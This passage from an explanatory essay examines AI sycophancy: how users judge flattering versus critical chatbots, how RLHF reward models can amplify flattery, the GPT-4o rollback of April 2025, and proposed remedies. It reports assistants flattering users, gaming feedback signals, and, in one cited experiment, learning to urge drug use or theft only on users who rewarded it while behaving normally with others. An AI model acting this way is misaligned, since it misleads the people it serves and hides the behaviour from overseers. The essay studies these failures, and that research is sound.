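The participants had not read them, and the conclusions they could reasonably draw depend on which kind of bias they thought likely. Suppose a woman is 80 per cent sure of her view on gun control. She thinks that half of all chatbots agree with everybody, while the other half answer independently and are right three times in four. If a chatbot disagrees with her, it must be one of the independent ones, and her confidence in her view should fall to 57 per cent. If she thinks that the first half instead always argue against the user, the same disagreement should make her 74 per cent sure that this chatbot is one of them, and her confidence in her view should fall only to 74 per cent.

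So a user who suspects chatbots of flattery should take their disagreement seriously, while one who suspects them of partisanship has some reason to ignore it. Rathje's participants judged the chatbots as if they had considered only partisanship. They may have been motivated to suspect it, since it is the more comfortable suspicion for someone whose views are under attack. But it may also have come to mind first because most people have heard more accusations of political bias than of flattery.

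The disagreeable chatbots still made people's attitudes less extreme and less certain, while the validating ones did the opposite. Rathje and colleagues also found that one-sided facts explained the validating chatbots' effect on attitudes, while validation explained why people enjoyed talking to them. If a chatbot selects facts to suit its user, a less gushing tone would therefore make it less enjoyable but not much less misleading.

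In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described the AI that took their side as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The preprint of this research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), adds that people mentioned objectivity about equally often whether the AI had approved of them or criticised them. This differs from Rathje's result, possibly because personal conflicts, such as a quarrel with a flatmate, don't involve political parties. Sinclair and Kunda found that people who want to discredit a critic use a stereotype if one is available, and a critic who seems to support an opposing party is easy to accuse of bias. The two teams also measured perceptions differently. Cheng's team counted remarks that participants volunteered, which is a less sensitive measure than Rathje's direct question.

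People notice flattery when researchers ask about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than other chatbots. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical score for the flattering chatbots was higher than about 99 per cent of scores for the others. The gap was very large for uncritical agreement and obsequiousness, and much smaller for excitement. People who call a flattering AI objective may be able to see the flattery but not think to look for it.

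### Accusing the AI of bias beforehand

President Trump and Elon Musk have accused AI of being "woke", while some Democrats have said that it reproduces racial and gender bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how such accusations affect people whom an AI then contradicts. They recruited 2,144 Americans who believed at least one of six claims that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that trade deficits shrink national wealth. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view while remaining truthful.

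Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources sympathetic to the opposing party. Others read a stronger version that also described the possible political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Democrats saw him with Trump, and Republicans saw him with the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. A third group read about bias in general, and a fourth saw a blank screen.

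After the conversation, people who had seen the blank screen agreed with their original claim 1.20 points less, on a scale from 0 to 4. Among those who had read the stronger accusation, agreement fell by 0.86 points, a 28 per cent smaller drop. In the blank-screen group, 34 per cent abandoned the claim completely, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read the accusation.

Participants who had read the stronger accusation also wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of being more dismissive. Like Ditto's participants after a bad test result, they seem to have put in more effort instead of simply refusing to believe what they were told.

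The experiment shows how much an accusation of bias reduces ChatGPT's influence on people who read the accusation. It does not show that people invent bias to protect their opinions, because discounting a source after such a warning is reasonable. People can doubt an argument's source and still find the argument good. ChatGPT had nearly three-quarters of its usual effect even on people who had just read the stronger accusation.

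Most people who saw a blank screen instead of an accusation had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's political bias, even though it had contradicted all of them. Republicans in this group were more likely than Democrats to say that it was biased against their party. Republicans had also heard more accusations beforehand, and some researchers have found that language models do lean left on political issues in the United States. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not include people whom ChatGPT had agreed with, so they can't say whether the contradiction itself made anyone more suspicious.

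### The same words from a person

To test whether people dismiss criticism more readily from a machine, researchers have to keep the words the same and change only the supposed author. Cheng and colleagues did this in one of their experiments with imagined quarrels. All 801 participants read replies written by an AI, but half believed the replies came from another person.

They rated the AI lower than the supposed person on seven-point scales, by 0.64 points for the quality of the reply, 0.56 for performance trust and 1.09 for moral trust. The gap in moral trust was larger than the difference between an approving reply and a critical one. It may have little to do with criticism, since many people would hesitate to credit a machine with integrity or goodwill whatever it had told them.

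The label did not significantly affect whether the reply changed participants' minds. Criticism from an AI was about as effective as the same criticism from a person at making participants feel they were in the wrong and willing to make amends. Approval had the opposite effect and was equally effective from either source. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

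The supposed person was also a stranger. A user might trust an old friend's criticism more than an AI's because the friend knows her, or less because the friend has taken sides. An employee who suspects a colleague of wanting her job might prefer to hear from an AI that her report is poor, because the AI has nothing to gain. But people may also find it easier to tell themselves that a machine doesn't understand their work. An experiment with real work and real colleagues could test both ideas.

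### What the ratings measured

A low rating alone does not show that a user is discrediting the AI. Questions about its competence, reliability and bias come closer to measuring this, but none of these experiments included uninvolved observers, so it is hard to say how much of a low score comes from being the target of the criticism. The table shows which judgement of the AI each result concerns.

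| Study | What users judged | Result for AI that criticised or disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Naveed and Fain, policy discussions | Reliability | Less trust in its information and reasoning than in the default's |
| Naveed and Fain, policy discussions | Liking | Lower on respect and satisfaction than all other versions |
| Naveed and Fain, emails | Nothing (drafts only) | No significant difference in final quality |
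| Cheng and colleagues | Competence and reliability | Lower than for AI that approved |
| Cheng and colleagues | Bias | Mentions of objectivity about as common as for AI that approved |
| Cheng and colleagues | Overall quality and willingness to return | Lower than for AI that approved |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice of three | Competence | No difference in how often people chose an AI for the most useful advice |
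| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice of three | Liking | Chosen less often than the agreeable version |
| *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* | Bias | Seen as highly biased, while validating chatbots seemed unbiased |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison, blank-screen group | Bias | Most had no strong opinion, and Republicans suspected more bias against their party than Democrats did |

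## From users' ratings to the training of AI assistants

A teacher who needs good ratings has a reason to grade generously, but he still decides how to grade. A company that builds an AI assistant can change its behaviour directly, by training it to give more of the answers people rate highly. If users mark down answers that criticise them, this training could make assistants more flattering without anyone intending it.

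This could happen only if users' dislike of criticism affects the ratings a company collects and those ratings then change how the assistant answers. The evidence is better for some of these steps than for others.

### How ratings become training

Many companies pay people to choose the better of two responses to a request. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, paid workers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request, according to Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. On the public site Chatbot Arena, visitors type requests and vote between two responses, usually from different models. In products such as ChatGPT, users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that companies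 are increasingly interested in training on these clicks, which are free and arrive continuously.

A ChatGPT user who asks about her own essay receives criticism of her own work, whereas a paid worker who reads an AI's criticism of a stranger's essay is a detached observer, even if she is pretending to be its author. Visitors to Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own requests, but many probably come to test the models and have little at stake. Paid workers can also happen to have something at stake, when the AI contradicts a belief they share with the person who wrote the request.

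Training involves far too many responses for people to rate them all. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people would choose. It gives every response a score, and a standard formula called the Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50 per cent. It is 73 per cent if A scores one point more and 88 per cent if A scores two points more. The difference between the scores is the log-odds of choosing A, the scale Thaler used for trust in a news outlet. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions match people's choices as closely as possible.

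They then give the assistant a prompt, have it write several responses, score them, and adjust it so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Usually they also penalise it for moving too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this process ("RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback):

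new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β (beta) is how strongly the training favours high scores. Any feature that is more common among high-scoring responses becomes more common in the assistant's answers, whether or not the raters cared about it.

### An illustrative example

Suppose that people ask an AI for feedback on a piece of writing, and that it can give a candid answer or a flattering one. Raters with no stake in the writing prefer the candid answer by 1.0 in log-odds. Raters who wrote the piece see the same merits in it, but criticism of their own work costs it 1.5. If the writers make 30 per cent of the comparisons, the choices look like this:

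| Raters | Share of comparisons | Advantage of the candid answer | How often they choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake in the writing | 70% | 1.0 | 73% |
| Wrote the piece | 30% | −0.5 | 38% |
| Both together | 100% | 0.51 | 62.5% |

A reward model that can't distinguish writers from neutral raters will give candour a value of 0.51, about half of what the neutral raters gave it. It still favours candour, and would do so as long as writers made less than about 65 per cent of the comparisons.

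The penalty of 1.5 is invented but realistic. The NeurIPS authors' 82 per cent preference for favourable reviews is also about 1.5 in log-odds, though some of that preference may have been justified.

More ratings would not remove the effect, because moods that vary at random cancel out as the data grow, but a shift that always goes in the same direction does not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this point about paid raters who are stressed or distressed, using the same method of averaging choices over raters in different states. The paper proposes a hypothesis and contains no data.

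The outcome is worse if the reward model can detect when people are asking about their own work. Suppose the neutral raters mostly judged answers to other kinds of request, so that nearly everyone who rated feedback on a cover letter had written the letter. The reward model would then assign candour a value of 1.0 in general and −0.5 for cover letters.

Training can turn this small preference into a strong tendency. If the assistant starts out equally likely to be candid or flattering and β is 4, training with the pooled reward model makes it candid about 88 per cent of the time. Training with the reward model that recognises people's own work makes it flatter them 88 per cent of the time, although the writers chose flattery in only 62 per cent of comparisons. A company with few ratings from recipients could therefore still end up with an assistant that flatters them if those ratings are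 concentrated in requests for feedback.

### Whether people's choices favour agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early study of real preference data. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated beliefs. They estimated how much each feature affected the human raters' choices when the others stayed the same.

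Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people chose. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points, so the preference for responses that matched the user's beliefs was mild, and it was one of several.

Paid workers had no pride to protect in these comparisons. They may have favoured agreement because they shared the user's belief, because agreement seemed kinder, or because they couldn't tell that it was wrong. Sharma and colleagues tested the last of these with 266 common misconceptions. They showed workers one response that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, and another that agreed with it. To make the second response as persuasive as possible, they picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The workers, who could not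 look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. Even detached observers who want the truth can therefore prefer a flattering response.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, asked the same question again in 2026, using three datasets and paying more attention to whether agreement was deserved. An AI grader scored each response from 0, for a strong challenge to the user, to 6, for explicit validation. On a test set, the grader had matched the majority verdict of three human graders 92 per cent of the time. The datasets were HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. For Community Alignment, which is used to study differences in values, people in five countries compared four responses at a time. The last column below leaves out pairs with equal scores.

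| Dataset | Chosen response more validating | Equal | Chosen response less validating | More validating response won, where the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The preference for validation was often strongest where the user was right, as one would expect from good raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple story that people teach models to flatter because they like agreement. They add that a model trained on data in which many users are right could still learn that agreement in general earns a reward.

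Their results also bear on whether recipients are harsher than observers. If rating answers to their own requests made people much fonder of praise, Chatbot Arena should show a larger gap than HH-RLHF. Overall it does not, and for users' correct claims about their own actions and work, the gap was smaller in Chatbot Arena (11.5 points against 15.1). But when users made unjustified moral or personal claims, such as those people make about a quarrel, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. The datasets differ in their requests, models and instructions to raters, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of being the recipient.

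That effect is the least certain part of the argument. The user experiments described earlier had no detached observers for comparison. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that training on ratings from the people who wrote the requests will produce more sycophancy than training on ratings from independent people. They expect this because people favour answers that match their own beliefs, and a person who wrote a mistaken request holds the mistaken belief. Their reason is not wounded pride. Researchers could test the conjecture by having writers rate an AI's feedback on their own drafts, having strangers rate the same feedback, and training a separate reward model on each set of ratings.

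### What training does with the preference

If a reward model favours agreement, training an assistant with it should make the assistant more agreeable. Shapira and colleagues tested both whether reward models favour agreement and whether training with them has this effect. For the first test, they took factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

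The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. On questions where the reward model scored agreement higher than correction, the chosen response agreed with the user more often as the number of candidates grew. On most questions the reward model scored correction higher, and there the chosen response agreed less often as the number grew.

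Whether a reward model favours agreement depends on how decisively agreeing responses win or lose, as well as how often. In Shapira and colleagues' mathematical analysis, a few agreeing responses that almost always lose can outweigh many that narrowly win. If people slightly prefer mild flattery but strongly reject blatant flattery, candid responses can still score higher on average.

Evidence from assistants that companies or researchers have actually trained is mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that two kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic's Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning. The model's feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked it, which is the closest to what a writer meets when she asks about her draft. The model also repeated users' mistakes more often, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. But when the researchers used the same reward model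 only to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes less often. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports a counter-example, in which reinforcement learning added little to a model's sycophancy. The paper compares OpenChat-3.5 with Starling-LM, which was trained from it by reinforcement learning, on feedback about 100 poems. Starling-LM was clearly sycophantic. Its feedback became more positive for 70 per cent of the poems when the user claimed to like them, and for only 7 per cent when the user claimed to dislike them.

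Some sycophancy starts earlier still. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models on multiple-choice questions. The versions ranged from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to finished assistants. Every base model already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The tendency to abandon a correct answer after the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every later version.

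Some of those later versions had learned only to imitate good responses and had never trained on preferences, so ratings can't be the only cause of this behaviour. Ratings may still contribute indirectly, because developers sometimes take the good responses from existing assistants, which may have trained on preferences. Other researchers cited by Yao and colleagues found that this kind of yielding grew mainly during preference training. None of these findings concern feedback on people's own work, for which nobody has traced the training stages in the same way.

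Williams and colleagues trained an assistant using only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from AI models that stood in for users, some of which approved when the assistant endorsed a bad plan. Within a few rounds, an assistant that had begun with safety training was encouraging such users to take drugs or steal. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded this, the assistant learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else, much as the reward model in the example scores flattery higher only on people's own work. The simulated users were much cruder than real ones, so the experiment shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

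### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A less extreme example occurred in a real product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on many reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company added that user feedback sometimes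 favours more agreeable responses. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The company also relied on users' opinions to decide whether to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it. If users give criticism low ratings, such a trial can't catch an assistant that has learned to avoid criticising them, because the trial has the same bias as the training signal.

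This is the strongest evidence that ratings from recipients have affected a widely used assistant, since it comes from the company that trained it. The cause is still uncertain, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery went away. Other parts of the update could have contributed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short profile of the user before a question raised undeserved agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any new training.

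OpenAI's account also does not show that users clicked thumbs-down because an answer had criticised them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the repeated retraining of a chat model in a live product, reports a more innocent reason why clicks reward flattery. Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the AI was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model that predicted clicks learned to favour such remarks. Users also rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even if it led to a better answer. The developers judged predicted clicks unsuitable as a direct training reward and used them only as extra scores for ranking candidate responses.

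### Using other people's ratings

The most obvious remedy is to ask people who have no stake in the work. In the illustrative example, removing the writers' ratings raises the learned value of candour from 0.51 to 1.0. But strangers know less about the work, so a paid worker who skims the draft may admire a confident but mistaken criticism. In Sharma's results on misconceptions, outsiders make the opposite error and accept confident flattery.

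Companies could ask writers whether the AI understood the draft and ask qualified outsiders whether its advice was good. This would cost far more than counting clicks. It might not remove all the bias, because a writer who dislikes the advice may be quicker to say that the AI misunderstood her, as the NeurIPS authors were with their reviewers.

An AI judge's instructions can lead it to reward flattery, even though it has no pride. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading criteria for 20 desirable values that they had selected as likely to encourage agreement. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model on the criteria for each value, and another on criteria for its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the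 models trained on the selected values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposites. The gap is small, and 20 values picked at random moved the rate in both directions. Developers can read and rewrite an AI judge's criteria, which is harder to do with a crowd's preferences.

### Asking after people have tried the advice

Another option is to collect ratings only once users know how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. The researchers trained one version on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer needed. AI models gave the ratings and simulated the outcomes.

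The researchers then had 200 people shop with one version or the other. Participants rated the assistant on a five-point scale after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements.

| Version trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Share who regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
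| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost equal, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest assistant. This is good evidence that delayed ratings can improve advice whose results are easy to check. Feedback on a short story can't be checked against a fact like the television's resolution. A cover letter has an outcome, but a good one may fail because a better candidate applied. The delay can also bring back the original problem, because someone who ignored sound advice and then failed may blame the assistant. Liang's participants had little room to do this because they were judging a plain fact about a product.

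### Separating accuracy from tone

Companies could ask users to rate an answer's accuracy and tone separately, and train on the accuracy ratings. The earlier evidence suggests that this would help less than one might hope, because people disappointed by a verdict also rate its source as less competent.

Separate questions are more useful when different people answer them. Users are the best judges of whether a tone was hurtful, and a company can check many factual claims without them. The company then has to decide how much weight to give each score. The GPT-4o update shows why this decision matters. According to OpenAI, the trouble came from a change in the balance between signals that were each useful.

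### Correcting for the verdict

If a company keeps recipients' ratings, it can try to estimate and subtract the effect of criticism, as Wang and colleagues proposed for authors' ratings of reviewers. It would first need to label each response as critical or favourable. In the illustrative example, candour has an advantage of 1.0 among neutral raters and −0.5 among writers, so the company would estimate the penalty at 1.5 and add that to each rating a writer gave a critical response.

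This works only if both groups rated responses of similar quality. Otherwise, as with reviewers, the correction would treat justified complaints as bias. A company could reduce that risk by having both groups rate the same responses, at least for a sample.

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward instead of the ratings. When a user holds a false belief, the developer subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of any response that agrees with it. The researchers derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the assistant more sycophantic. In the example, where the reward model scores flattery about people's own work 0.5 higher than candid answers, that penalty is 0.5. Both kinds of answer would then score the same, and the assistant would flatter as often as it did before training. A larger penalty would make it more candid.

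In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, a penalty for signs of sycophancy reduced it more than training on the original reward, even with the Starling reward model, which had not encouraged sycophancy much.

The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement, because training can teach the assistant to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example with flattery too subtle to be detected. It also requires a way to tell when the user is wrong. That is possible for a question about geography, but when a writer thinks her essay is excellent, someone has to judge the essay to determine whether praising it is flattery. Penalising all praise would teach the assistant to find fault with good work.
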